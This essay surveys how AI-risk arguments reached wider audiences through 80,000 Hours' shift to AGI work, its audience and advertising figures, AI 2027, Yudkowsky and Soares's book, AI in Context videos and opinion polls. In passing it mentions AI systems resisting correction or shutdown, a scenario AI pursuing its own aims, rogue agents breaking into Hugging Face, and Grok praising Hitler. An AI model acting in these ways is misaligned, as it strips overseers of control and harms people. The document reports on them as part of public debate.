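80,000 Hours compares problems by their importance, their tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and their neglectedness (how few people already work on them). If two problems are equally important, and every doubling of the workforce solves the same share of either, an extra person would achieve 200 times as much on a problem with 5,000 people working on it as on one with a million. 80,000 Hours (2026) makes a similar argument about AI, contrasting the few thousand people who work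 on its gravest risks with the millions who work on conventional social issues.

Tractability is harder to establish. The organisation's main argument for it is that laws, norms and institutions for AI are still taking shape, so people have a chance to influence them. That is a good reason for people who know what to do to act early, but weaker evidence that newcomers will make things better. 80,000 Hours' judgement about importance also depends on its longtermism, which many of its readers may not share.

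In September 2026, the main menu on 80,000 Hours' page *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed seven core problems in this order: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health, and climate change.

The rest of the service helps people act on the ranking. A newsletter and a podcast of long interviews keep them interested, sometimes for years. A job board lists openings. Some people also get a call with an adviser, who talks through their doubts and may introduce them to someone in the field. As at CFAR's workshops, those introductions can matter as much as the advice.

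Jared Wilhelm, who had worked for the US government for more than two decades, went through most of these steps. In 80,000 Hours' *We’ve Been Blown Away by the Support for Our Book Launch*, he recalls deciding to leave in 2025 without knowing what to do next. A fighter pilot who shared his cubicle at the Pentagon asked whether he had heard of 80,000 Hours. He hadn't, but he soon read its career reviews, talked to its advisers and read its book. He now works on AI policy. The organisation selected this success story to promote the book, but it does show that the method can reach an experienced official, and LessWrong seldom attracts such people.

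### How AI reached the top of the list

In its early years 80,000 Hours was best known for "earning to give", the idea of taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary to effective charities. The standard examples were charities that fight disease in poor countries, because donors could see good evidence of what their money did. People could accept this advice without holding any view about AI or the distant future.

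By 2016 80,000 Hours ranked AI as the most pressing problem, and for years it gave more priority to existential risks than most effective altruists did, though it still covered many other topics. It became more cautious about some of its older advice after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the most famous person earning to give, and the 2023 edition of the career guide used him as a cautionary tale. Around this time 80,000 Hours also gave factory farming and war between great powers more prominence on its problem list. One reader took this as a move away from relying entirely on longtermism.

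In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people prepare for AGI, which it thought companies could plausibly develop by 2030. This was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought people had only a limited time to influence AGI before governments settled the laws around it.

80,000 Hours has given different audiences different dates for advanced AI. In the version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) on its own website, it described AGI as plausible "within the next decade". In its 2026 strategy, it says that AI able to do the most economically valuable intellectual work will probably exist by 2040 and could arrive much sooner. It chose the later date so that the document would not become outdated.

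The change affected the podcast, which had covered a wide range of topics, more than advising, which already gave priority to people interested in AI. The organisation kept its old articles on other problems online but stopped planning new ones, unless the subject affected how AI turns out. Staff were to ask how much a piece of work helped to make AI go better, which still allowed topics such as pandemics that AI might help someone to cause. The job board could still list jobs unrelated to AI, but they had to meet a higher standard.

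### What supporters of the broader advice feared losing

When 80,000 Hours (2025) posted the announcement on the EA Forum, hundreds of people voted on the objections. One of the most popular objections came from zdgroff, a commenter who worked on AI full-time and thought it was probably the most pressing problem. He argued that 80,000 Hours attracts people through a general wish to do good and would lose some of them by concentrating on one cause. In a survey of effective altruists, about 30% had said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on the cause they cared about most.

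Arden Koehler, who runs the organisation's website, accepted that its audience might shrink, but hoped to gain other people, such as older professionals who respond to urgency. She argued that even a smaller audience could do more good in total, because some careers achieve far more than others. This may be true, but it depends on which readers leave. If the broad advice drew in people who came for global health and later moved to AI, a site that leads with AI might lose some future recruits. Chana Messinger, another staff member, called this loss "definitely a hit" but thought it worth taking.

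Several people asked why 80,000 Hours didn't set up a separate organisation for AI. In the most popular comment, Rockwell pointed out that 80,000 Hours had been refined over thirteen years, ranked high in search results and had the community's trust, advantages that smaller projects could not quickly replace. She added that if AGI really were five years away, the world would need specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. Cody Fenwick replied for 80,000 Hours that it might still create a second website, but that the main decision was how to use its existing staff, site and connections. He thought the site failed to convey how urgent the staff believed the problem was.

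The change also caused trouble for student groups. Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago, had been encouraging students finishing an introductory course on effective altruism to apply for a career call. He already felt uneasy about presenting the calls as advice on any cause, and now expected to send students elsewhere. Nick Laing, another critic, said that sending someone for general advice that could lead only to AI would feel like "a bit of a bait and switch". Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the announcement had improved matters, because an adviser with strong views should disclose them.

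CFAR had faced the same difficulty when it taught open-minded reasoning while hoping that its students would work on AI. A commenter called Jason distinguished between career advisers who, like most therapists, try to keep their own opinions out of the conversation and those who recruit for what they think is best. Being open about recruiting lets people decide whether they want it, as Nanda said, but a student who wanted neutral advice still has to find it elsewhere. Other commenters suggested Probably Good, a smaller service that covers many causes, and Animal Advocacy Careers.

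A more philosophical dispute concerned the assumptions behind the new focus. According to zdgroff, putting existential risk first may require "fanaticism", meaning that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else. Koehler replied that the risks from AGI are likely enough that fanaticism isn't necessary, though one may need to care somewhat about future people. Her reply works well against the charge of fanaticism, since a 5% chance of disaster is large enough to worry about without it, but it gives less support for putting AI before every other cause. As another commenter observed, charities for farm animals or global health may well do more good per dollar if only the near future counts.

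Håkon Harnes asked how the organisation's reputation would fare if AI levelled off. Koehler said it would probably suffer, but that a levelling off would be good for the world and she would still be glad to have said what she believed. untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours promise to return to its broader focus if investment in AI fell below a set amount or models missed a set benchmark by 2030. The organisation had said only that it would look for signs that its plan was failing and would need strong reasons to change course. AI has not levelled off since, so the reputational danger looks smaller than it did in 2025.

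Some of the anger was about how the change was decided and announced. Laing found the announcement tone-deaf towards people who had spent years on other causes. *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, by a young newcomer, said the change might be justified but criticised how little say the community had been given. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, apologised for the hurt. He also said that the organisation's purpose was "not to get people into EA", though some of its supporters had assumed it was.

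### How many people it reaches

The fullest figures are in a review published in September 2025 by 80,000 Hours, which admitted that the review was "more positively framed than it otherwise would be", partly because problems take longer to explain. The yearly totals are still useful.

| Measure | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 3,451,562 | 4,585,338 | 6,610,707 |
| Newsletter subscribers at the end of the year | 179,337 | 279,037 | 562,535 |
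| Hours of podcast listening | 128,881 | 275,194 | 374,880 |
| Applications for advice | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Clicks on job vacancies | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |

The organisation also knew of 142 people who had found a job or another opportunity in 2024 through its job board. The 2024 figures of 6.6 million, 562,535, 9,444, 1,317 and 142 are not successive stages of one group, because one person can visit the site many times, many subscribers joined years earlier, and someone can find a vacancy on the job board without applying for a call. The 142 opportunities also include volunteer projects and grants, and some had nothing to do with AI.

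People spent about 157,000 hours reading the 80,000 Hours site in 2024, an average of less than a minute and a half per visit. The podcast has a much smaller audience, but people spend far more time on it, roughly 375,000 hours a year. A job advertisement on the Effective Altruism website in May 2026 said the 80,000 Hours site had 3.5 million visitors a year. That figure is probably still too high, but it is a better guide to the number of people than the number of visits is.

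Advice calls with 80,000 Hours have become much harder to get. The organisation held about one call for every three applications in 2020 and about one for every seven in 2024. Applications had grown tenfold and the team could not keep up, so it raised its standards for accepting applicants. People who had a call rated its usefulness 6 out of 7 on average. The organisation has also begun to offer calls to talented people who haven't applied but could soon contribute to AI safety.

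The best description of 80,000 Hours' users comes from its 2022 survey, before the change of focus. It found that 66% were men and 32% women, nearly half were aged 25 to 34, and about 17% had a PhD or were studying for one. LessWrong's census had a smaller share of women, so career advice seems to reach a somewhat broader group than essays on reasoning, though still a very educated one. Among respondents, 59% named AI as one of the most pressing problems, 49% named climate change, and 47% named poverty and health.

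That survey probably overstates how persuasive 80,000 Hours is, because staff advertised the survey in the newsletter and on the podcast, and wrote personally to people they knew they had helped. Also, 61% of respondents had already heard of effective altruism when they came across 80,000 Hours. The organisation is unlikely to have been their starting point, even if it eventually moved them to act. Among effective altruists generally, it is still one of the most common ways into the movement.

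### What the advertising achieved

From the start of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and paid recommendations from YouTube presenters. The campaigns reached hundreds of millions of people and, on average, met or exceeded the organisation's expectations. In the second quarter of 2025, it examined who the campaigns had brought in. It concluded that the adverts were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted, and cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

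The newsletter shows how both judgements could be right. It gained about 283,000 subscribers in 2023 and 2024. If the whole $4.8 million had been spent on adverts for the newsletter, and those adverts had brought in every new subscriber, each would have cost about $17. But the organisation wants people to change careers. If one subscriber in 1,000 eventually did useful work as a result, the cost would be $17,000 a person, which most funders of AI safety would think a bargain. If only one in 20,000 did, it would be $340,000.

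In its strategy, 80,000 Hours describes its target readers as English-speaking students and professionals, mostly aged 18 to 45, who are exceptionally able and willing to think impartially about how to help others. It expects a few of them to achieve far more than the rest. An advert on a popular YouTube channel mostly reaches people outside this group, some of whom may subscribe without ever wanting a new job.

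80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 acknowledges that the newsletter grew more slowly and website visits fell after the cut. The organisation had therefore paid for some of its 6.6 million visits in 2024, so the figure overstates how many people were looking for this sort of advice on their own. It continued some paid marketing and later built a small team for it.

The cuts spared the book giveaway. New newsletter subscribers can ask for a free book, and the organisation gave away 45,026 copies in 2022, 45,459 in 2023 and 32,312 in 2024. The total, nearly 123,000, is almost six times the whole Russian printing of HPMOR. Asking for a book shows a little more interest than clicking on an advert, though many copies presumably remain unread.

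### Jobs and headhunting

The job board listed about 5,500 vacancies in 2024, and users clicked on them almost a million times. There were 142 known placements, or one for roughly every 6,800 clicks. The true number of placements may be up to three times higher, because people often forget to report a new job or report it much later.

In late 2025 the organisation instead surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 placements it had not known about. At the 45 that gave usable answers, people from the job board made up 20.8% of the top candidates, a large share for one website. Employers also reported more weak applicants than in 2024, though their median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10. A popular job board may easily increase the number of weak applicants, since each extra reader can apply for many posts with very little effort.

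These figures don't measure how many people the job board brought into the field. Without the board, someone determined to work on AI safety might have seen the same vacancy elsewhere, or the employer might have hired a runner-up who was nearly as good. In either case, the board made little difference to how much work got done, even though the hire came through it.

The headhunting service has tried harder to deal with this problem. Hiring managers describe the person they need, and 80,000 Hours sends them a list of candidates. It first ran such a service from 2018 to January 2021, stopped when advising seemed better value, and started again in 2023. By mid-2025 it had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 placements where its work had some real effect, about one per 20 searches. In the 15 strongest cases that year, the employer had not been considering the person, and the person had not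 applied by any other route.

A search used to take a staff member two to five hours, but in 2025 the team automated it with AI and cut this to as little as five minutes. By the end of that year the team had decided that a few excellent lists were worth more than many good ones, and had people do more of the work again, with AI's help. The service had grown a good deal by August 2026. De Santis's *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* describes a database of more than 16,000 candidates and 187 searches for 79 organisations in the previous quarter. The service had helped to place more than 40 people since 2025.

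Yet about half the people who got the jobs had never been in the database. Some of them may have known 80,000 Hours through its website or podcast without giving their details. Still, employers find many of their recruits through other contacts, even when they have asked the best-known career service in the field for help. De Santis calls the breadth and quality of this data the biggest constraint on the headhunting team.

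### The 2026 book and new audiences

In May 2026 Penguin Random House published a new edition of the career guide, Todd's *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. The organisation had agreed to the book before narrowing its focus, but went ahead anyway. *80,000 Hours is coming to bookstores in May* (Bella and 80000_Hours, 2026) cites surveys suggesting that more than 95% of college graduates have never heard of the organisation. The self-published 2017 edition reached about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hoped the new one would reach about 200,000 within two years.

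The book introduces AI in the older, more gradual way. It asks which problem is most pressing only in the fifth chapter, after readers have considered what makes a good job and how much difference one person can make. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of gifting the 80000 Hours book* (2026), a recent graduate called hazza describes giving copies to four friends. Answering a question from Laing, who didn't want to recommend a book that pushed AI on friends who would never work on it, hazza adds in the comments that the book's best guess at the most pressing problem is loss of control over AI. The book also covers pandemics, animal welfare and global health, and says that the ranking may change.

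Early sales were good enough for the bestseller lists. Todd reported in *This feels like my life's work, and it's out today* that the book had reached first place in its Amazon category in both Britain and the United States. Penguin's British edition of *80,000 Hours* is labelled an "instant Sunday Times bestseller", and the American edition is billed as a national bestseller. These rankings don't show how many copies were sold, and the organisation had urged its supporters to order early because advance orders count towards the first week. A strong first week partly reflects loyalty among people who already knew the advice, so it is weak evidence that the book has reached the other 95%.

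The organisation has also tried to reach Chinese students in English-speaking countries, who can already use its English website and some of whom will return to a country with several leading AI companies. It named this as one of the marketing team's next tasks in September 2025, when it was moving money out of general advertising. By early 2026 the team's main job was launching the book. A forthcoming Chinese translation for Taiwan and Hong Kong will use traditional characters, while readers in mainland China mostly use simplified ones. The organisation still hoped to arrange a mainland launch.

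By early 2026 80,000 Hours had 50 staff and was testing a chatbot that helps people prepare for advising calls and look for jobs. It counts the AI models that answer its readers' questions as part of its audience, since a student may ask a chatbot for career advice and never open the site. Its material on AI has also moved beyond careers, most visibly in its AI in Context videos. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published in November 2026, Wiblin (2026) addressed people who fear a catastrophe but can't change jobs, and suggested seven projects that millions of them could help with. He argued that large majorities in the United States and Europe already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that few of them treat it as a priority when they vote or talk to politicians.

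## Scenarios, bestsellers and video: the general public since 2023

Before 2023, people who didn't read forums, philosophy books or careers websites were unlikely to hear a serious case that AI might end humanity. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google to speak freely about the danger, according to Fortune (2026). The same month the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

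Newspaper readers could learn from the statement who was worried, but not why. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters still endorsed the statement. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did so in a student survey the next year. People who wanted the reasons mostly still had to go to the older sources. In 2025 a scenario, a bestselling book and two YouTube videos brought those reasons to a much larger audience.

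### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 is a story about the next few years, written as a forecast with charts and footnotes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it free online in April 2025 with four co-authors, including Scott Alexander. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that do more and more of its research, so each new system arrives sooner than the last. China is close behind, which makes the company reluctant to slow down even when its best system seems to have aims of its own. Readers can then choose between two endings. In one, the company presses on and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and people keep control.

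Much of the scenario is Bostrom's argument about self-improving machines and projects racing each other, with characters and dates in place of his equation, which makes it far easier to retell to a friend. A BBC World Service video about the scenario was unusually successful for the BBC, and one by a YouTuber called Mithuna got about eight times her usual audience.

The scenario's website had about 5 million unique visitors in 2025, slightly more than LessWrong, but only 10 million page views to LessWrong's 22 million. Nearly all of the story is on one very long page, so the average of two pages per visitor doesn't show whether people read it through or left after the first paragraph. Lightcone, which designed the site, guesses that some 100 million people have come across the scenario through articles, videos and social media, but there is no good way to check that. J. D. Vance, the American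 vice-president, has read it. For people who want to influence policy, reaching him may matter more than reaching a million ordinary visitors.

The detail that makes the story memorable also makes it less likely to come true. As with Carlsmith's six premises, the probabilities multiply, so ten steps that are each 80% likely given the ones before have only about an 11% chance of all happening. A reader who finds every step believable may still come away thinking the whole story probable. YouGov noticed a related effect in a 2023 poll, in which 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, but larger shares were concerned about several particular causes, including AI. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried about one cause of extinction has a reason to worry about extinction in general.

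Critics have mostly attacked the scenario's dates. Even Lightcone's staff think the timetable is too short, though they still consider the scenario one of the most useful things written about the coming years. If the year in its title passes without the predicted events, the scenario will be easy to mock. The same events would be just as dangerous in 2035, but people who remember only the title may not reconsider the argument.

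### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky had spent years approaching the subject through essays on bias and the novel HPMOR. In September 2025, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book whose title states their conclusion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It starts from the familiar point that training can give an AI system goals nobody chose, and concludes that a superintelligence made this way would kill everyone. The book includes a fictional account of how this might happen and calls for an international halt.

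The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book nonfiction list, and eighth on the hardcover list. The rankings don't show how many copies it sold. Shortly before publication it had about 5,000 advance orders, and supporters heard that another 20,000 would be enough for first place. A book in seventh or eighth place may therefore have sold no more than several thousand copies that week. MIRI (2026) acknowledges that the book might never have made the list without the community's help. As with Todd's career guide, some of the first week's buyers already agreed with its argument.

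The attention lasted longer than such a campaign alone could explain. *The New Yorker*, *The Guardian* and Audible all named the book among the best of 2025. By March 2026 it was out in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian, and Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese editions were due within weeks. MIRI (2025) had also collected praise from people outside the usual circle, such as Emma Sky, a global affairs specialist at Yale. According to MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, millions of people have watched interviews with one or both authors, so many more have probably heard the argument from the authors than have read it.

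The book also reached politicians. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026 and cited it the following month when he announced a bill on keeping AI controllable. Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, who published a video of the meeting. A two-minute extract spread widely on Twitter.

Reviewers who already knew the field were less impressed than the general press. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, found the book more up to date and accessible than the authors' earlier work, but less coherent. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* is more sympathetic. While deciding on grants, Alexander had once asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with Harvard graduates or with Hinton as their spokesman, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". He writes that most people in AI safety, himself included,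 are uncertain and confused.

That certainty probably helped sell the book, but it gives newcomers a misleading idea of the field. Carlsmith, for example, was far from certain of catastrophe. Someone who knows only the title would think that everyone worried about AI considers extinction certain, and may reject the whole argument if they find a reason to doubt that.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Soares tested how an hour with the book's argument affects an audience's views. Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on 11 March 2026. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, and the audience questioned him for another 13. Audience members answered the same questions anonymously on their phones before and after the event. The main question was how probable they thought it was that AI would cause human extinction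 or a similarly severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

About 180 people attended the talk, and 89 completed the surveys before and after it. They chose their answers from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose by much less than 20 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

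The talk had the most effect on people who knew little about the subject. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average gain of 12 points. Those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may give more weight to the objections, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better. Since only two experts changed their estimate, the drop could also be due to chance.

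This audience was very unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and they already rated the danger far higher than most AI researchers do. More than four-fifths had heard at least a moderate amount about the danger and only one had heard nothing, so the evening introduced almost no one to the argument. Only four were undergraduates, while more than three times as many were retired.

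Soares also had an interest in the result, as the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the study. The audience answered straight after hearing him, and nobody asked them again a month later. People also became more confident in their estimates, newcomers most of all. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign of greater clarity, but an hour is a short time to become surer about such a hard question, and a good speaker can make people more confident whether or not he is right. Still, the survey shows that a live discussion can move people who are new to the subject and willing to listen.

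### Video, from Robert Miles to AI in Context

Robert Miles, a British presenter, made the best-known earlier videos explaining the argument. He first appeared on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, and started his own channel in 2017. He usually speaks to the camera and explains one idea at a time, such as why a robot might resist being switched off. The Long-Term Future Fund supported his work in 2019, in the same round as the application to give HPMOR to olympiad contestants. Like LessWrong's essays, his videos suit people who enjoy following a technical argument.

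In 2025, 80,000 Hours started a more cinematic video channel called AI in Context. Its presenter, Aric Floyd, is a former actor, and its producer came from the film world. The first long video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, retells the AI 2027 scenario. The second is about Grok, a chatbot made by one of Elon Musk's companies, which praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. Chana Messinger (2025) published unusually full figures for both videos in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*.

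| | AI 2027 video | Grok video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers to the channel | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | About $0.40 |

The team had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, but it got 8.9 million. An announcement to 80,000 Hours' 500,000 newsletter subscribers helped at first, but they cannot account for most of those views. As YouTube began recommending the video to strangers, the share who clicked on it rose. The video therefore seems to have appealed to people outside 80,000 Hours' existing following, something the organisation's advertising had often failed to do.

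Messinger credits the subject, the look of the film, Floyd's manner and the fact that it tells a story. The team also tried out many titles and thumbnails, which Messinger calls crucial. Support from Hank Green, one of YouTube's most popular science presenters, seems to have mattered less. He told his followers to watch the Grok video twice so that the site would show it to everybody. Views did not noticeably rise, although many commenters said they had subscribed because of him.

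Both videos took nine to eleven weeks to make and about 450 hours of staff time. On average, viewers watched a little over nine minutes of either video. In that time they can hear that some serious people fear AI, but they probably can't learn why those people think an AI system would resist correction.

### What an hour of viewing is worth

80,000 Hours needs a way to compare videos with its other services when deciding what to fund. Messinger compares an hour of viewing with an hour of reading on the organisation's website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the kind of person 80,000 Hours wants to reach, and they pay less attention. But most would never have found the organisation on their own, so more of any effect on them is due to the video. Messinger thinks an hour of viewing could reasonably be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour of reading.

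Dividing the AI 2027 video's 1.4 million viewing hours by 3 gives the equivalent of about 467,000 hours on the website, while dividing by 300 gives about 4,700. People spent about 157,000 hours reading the site in 2024. By this measure, the video, which cost $160,000 to make, was worth between about eleven days and three years of the website at its 2024 level of use. The video would equal one year of the website if an hour of viewing were worth about a ninth of an hour of reading, which is well within Messinger's range.

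The cost varies by just as much, from about 34 cents per equivalent hour to $34. Messinger says that even the higher figure compares well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. That is a reasonable argument for making more videos, but much weaker evidence that the videos have achieved anything, because the organisation wants people to do useful work and an hour on the website is only a proxy for that. Most of the site's value comes from a few readers who change careers, and the same would presumably be true of viewers.

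Messinger acknowledges that the team has no good data on who is watching or whether anyone behaves differently afterwards. If one view in 100,000 eventually led somebody to work on AI safety who would not have done so otherwise, the first video would have brought in 89 people for about $1,800 each. If the rate were one in 100 million, it would probably have brought in nobody. The views and hours watched would be the same in both cases.

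### How many people think of AI as a threat to survival

Polls can at least show whether the idea has spread. The most useful series comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of the subject. It asks Americans, without mentioning AI, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, and counts how many include AI. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

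Each of these surveys has only about 300 respondents, so chance could shift the latest figure by about 5 points either way. The respondents come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and its members probably use AI more than other Americans do. Some respondents contradicted themselves. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own, but the upward trend is too large to put down to chance.

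AI 2027, the book and both videos came out between the third and fourth surveys. The share who named AI grew by 9 points over those 20 months, then by 10 points in the next eight. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and the rogue agents of summer 2026, such as those that broke into Hugging Face, caused the later rise. People had also been using steadily better chatbots throughout. The works made to spread the argument may have contributed to the growth in concern, but real events appear to have contributed at least as much.

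More people pick AI when the pollster mentions it first. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put an open question like the Observatory's to 1,452 British adults in summer 2024, and 9% named AI. In a YouGov poll the year before, about 17% picked it from a list. The opposite happened with climate change, which 58% named unprompted and 38% chose from the list. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the danger from AI plausible only once somebody mentions it, or that they may think of it themselves but worry about sounding silly.

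Several American polls from 2026 show how much the wording matters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of registered voters, while *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) covers all adults.

| What pollsters asked Americans | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List three likely causes of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | August 2026 | 34% named AI |
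| Is human extinction because of AI likely? (Jain) | May–June 2026 | 27% said it was |
| Which two issues matter most to you? (Jain) | May–June 2026 | 6% included AI |
| Does it concern you that future AI could threaten human survival? (Quinnipiac) | September 2026 | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |

Saying you are "somewhat concerned" takes little commitment, so the 73% is less informative than Jain's figures. A quarter of all voters thought that AI would probably wipe out humanity but did not put it among their top two issues. Only about 2% thought so and did put it there. Some of the others may have answered carelessly, seen nothing a voter could do about it, or cared more about paying the rent. In Quinnipiac's poll, people were also more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%), the danger Bostrom and Yudkowsky write about.

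None of these polls shows how many people have heard the argument. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 76% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI by that summer, but the question was about AI in general. A respondent who lists "robots" as a threat may have heard the argument in an hour of AI in Context, or may be thinking of *The Terminator*.

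### A resignation with 115 million views

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and explained in a post on X that he believed the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press). The post soon had more than 115 million views. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before he would have received his company shares, so he no longer had anything to gain from talking up the company's value.

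Others had said similar things to far fewer people. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in its first two days. Fortune attributes the difference to a public more willing to listen, since Coxon's argument was not obviously new. If so, growing concern partly explains the post's success. The post cannot have caused the rise to 34% in the Observatory's survey, which came the month before.

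Later polls do not isolate its effect either. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared a week after the resignation, and Quinnipiac's results two weeks after that, but neither gives an earlier result for the same question about survival. Quinnipiac did ask in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the share expecting more harm barely changed, reaching 53% in September. A view on X also means only that the post appeared on someone's screen.

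The concern has become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reported 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Sanders's video may have contributed, as may dislike of technology billionaires close to the Republican party. This is a mixed result for people who want laws or treaties on AI, because an issue that belongs to one side gains committed supporters but loses the other side's votes.

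### Does a mass audience need the argument?

Matt Reardon, a critic of the first AI in Context video, complained that it did not make an argument. It shows a disaster unfolding and relies on viewers finding it believable. He thought the Grok video argued its case better, perhaps because it starts from something that really happened. The first video got more than three times as many views, but the Grok video's reasoning does not seem to have bored people, since those who started it watched slightly more of it. Messinger guesses that it spread less because it had a weaker ending and viewers shared it less in group chats.

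Some longtime AI safety workers object to outreach on this scale. In their view, most of the valuable work is done by a few exceptional thinkers, who need neither a softened message nor famous supporters. One participant in a recent discussion called Miles's videos the high point of public outreach, and would expect more of a newcomer who came through them than of one who came through 80,000 Hours' films. By this standard, a video that 5,000 mathematicians watched to the end would be better than one that 9 million people half watched.

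Others reply that nobody knows in advance who the exceptional people are, so it makes sense to put good explanations where anyone might find them. The older routes did not guarantee understanding either. An organiser who held retreats for about 60 people interested in AI safety in 2022 and 2023 judged that only two firmly grasped the central ideas of alignment. If that is typical, the older routes reached a small group of people who know less than they think, compared with a large general audience that knows a little.

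Much of the disagreement is about what role the audience is meant to play. Researchers need to understand why a proposed safeguard might fail, but a voter who wants the government to stop companies from building superintelligence needs only a few words. People rarely master the science behind other laws they support. But voters who have heard the conclusion without the reasons can easily change their minds when a confident opponent calls it science fiction. They may also support a badly designed law because it sounds tough.

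80,000 Hours has not settled what it wants its AI videos to lead viewers to do. Stien, who works at Animal Charity Evaluators, pointed out in a comment that campaigners have made many documentaries about farm animals without clear evidence that the films are a cost-effective way to help them. Stien asked what the AI videos were meant to achieve, since a film intended to start conversations should end differently from one intended to get people to write to their representatives. Messinger replied in January 2026 that this was the team's biggest open question.

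## Which routes people came by, and who they are

Millions of people have watched a video or read a post about the danger from AI, but very few will ever work on reducing it. Most of the evidence on how people came to this work is from two surveys that also cover other causes. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey covered people doing or considering longtermist work, which includes work on pandemics. The EA Survey covers effective altruists of every kind, including those whose main interest is global poverty or farm animals.

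### Whom the surveys cover

To choose their respondents, Rose and a colleague asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to suggest people who did or might do longtermist work, whose careers looked unusually valuable, and who had come to attention since mid-2017. One suggested test was whether the adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field.

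Open Philanthropy reports that 217 of the 242 people invited replied, an unusually high rate for a questionnaire that took about three hours, even one that paid $200. The results therefore describe the chosen group well, but they are a weaker guide to the whole field, because the advisers could suggest only people they knew, and some advisers worked for organisations that the respondents would later rate.

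The group was also highly educated. Open Philanthropy found that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. About 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one. About 44% had been undergraduates at a top-15 university, compared with roughly 15% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey.

The EA Survey is much easier to take part in, since people can reach it through links on websites and in newsletters. The 2024 round, the latest with published results, had 2,078 respondents. About 69% were men and 26% women, 75% were White, and the median age was 31. Nobody has a list of all effective altruists, so nobody can check how well the respondents represent the rest. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the round's findings on which problems respondents favour.

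Both surveys are old for a subject that changes this fast. Open Philanthropy's respondents first came across these ideas around 2015, and most of the influences they described date from 2015 to 2018. Even the 2024 EA Survey came before the AI 2027 scenario, Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller and 80,000 Hours' decision to concentrate on AI.

### How longtermists first heard

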